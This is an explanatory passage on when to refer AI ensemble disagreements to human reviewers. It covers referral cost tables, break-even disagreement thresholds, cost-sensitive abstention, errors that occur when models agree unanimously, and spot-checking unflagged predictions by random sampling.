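| Reviewer's error rate on flagged cases | Cost of referral | Saving per case |
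|---|---|---|
| 0% | €30 | €57 |
| 5% | €55 | €32 |
| 10% | €80 | €7 |
| 15% | €105 | −€18 |

If a reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, referral saves money when more than 11% of the flagged answers are wrong. Referring all 230 cases saves about €7,350. But cases on which the members disagree may also be hard for people, so the reviewer's error rate should be measured on flagged cases rather than ordinary ones. *READY or Not* (2026) treats human review as part of the system and measures their combined reliability.

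Some flagged cases may not be worth referring even when the average error rate is above 11%. Suppose the 100 flagged cases with the least disagreement include only 5 errors. Referring them costs €5,500 and avoids €2,500 in errors, a loss of €3,000. The other 130 cases include 35 errors, and referring only those would save €10,350. The threshold should therefore be at the level of disagreement where referring one more case would break even.

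A missed case, such as a fraud, may also cost more than a false alarm. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, calculate the break-even price of a review in this situation by adding up the savings from both kinds of avoided error and dividing by the number of referrals. If all errors cost the same and the reviewer is never wrong, this gives €87 in the example above.

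Some disagreements are not worth resolving. If the members' forecasts range from 10 to 25 admissions and the ward needs an extra nurse only above 30, a review is unlikely to change the decision. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) tested a rule for consulting people about the aspects of a case where their scores will probably differ most from the AI's. Rules that also factored in how much each aspect helps to predict the outcome did consistently better.

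### When the members agree on a wrong answer

These responses start only when the members disagree. RE-PRESENT did not re-query the models when at least four of the five agreed, and those questions accounted for about a third of the small models' first-round errors and 40% of the larger models'. Unanimous answers were right 95.5% of the time for the small models and 96.8% for the larger ones, so re-querying all of them would have taken a lot of computation to correct few errors. When the researchers tried it, accuracy on those questions hardly changed.

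How often models all agree on the same wrong answer depends on the subject. Liu's four models never did so on 60 problems from a mathematics competition, but they did on 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14.3% of questions from a broad knowledge test with up to ten options. On the knowledge test, unanimous answers were right only 70% of the time. The four models' overall accuracy on that test was 46%, well below what such models usually achieve, so the problem may be smaller when they run under better conditions.

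Reviewing every unflagged case is rarely affordable. In the referral example, 10 of the 770 unflagged predictions are wrong, so accepting an unflagged prediction costs about €6.50 on average, while reviewing it costs at least €30. Reviewing a random sample costs less and gives an estimate of how common these errors are. If a reliable check of 300 randomly chosen unflagged cases finds no errors, the error rate among all unflagged cases is probably below 1%, with 95% confidence.
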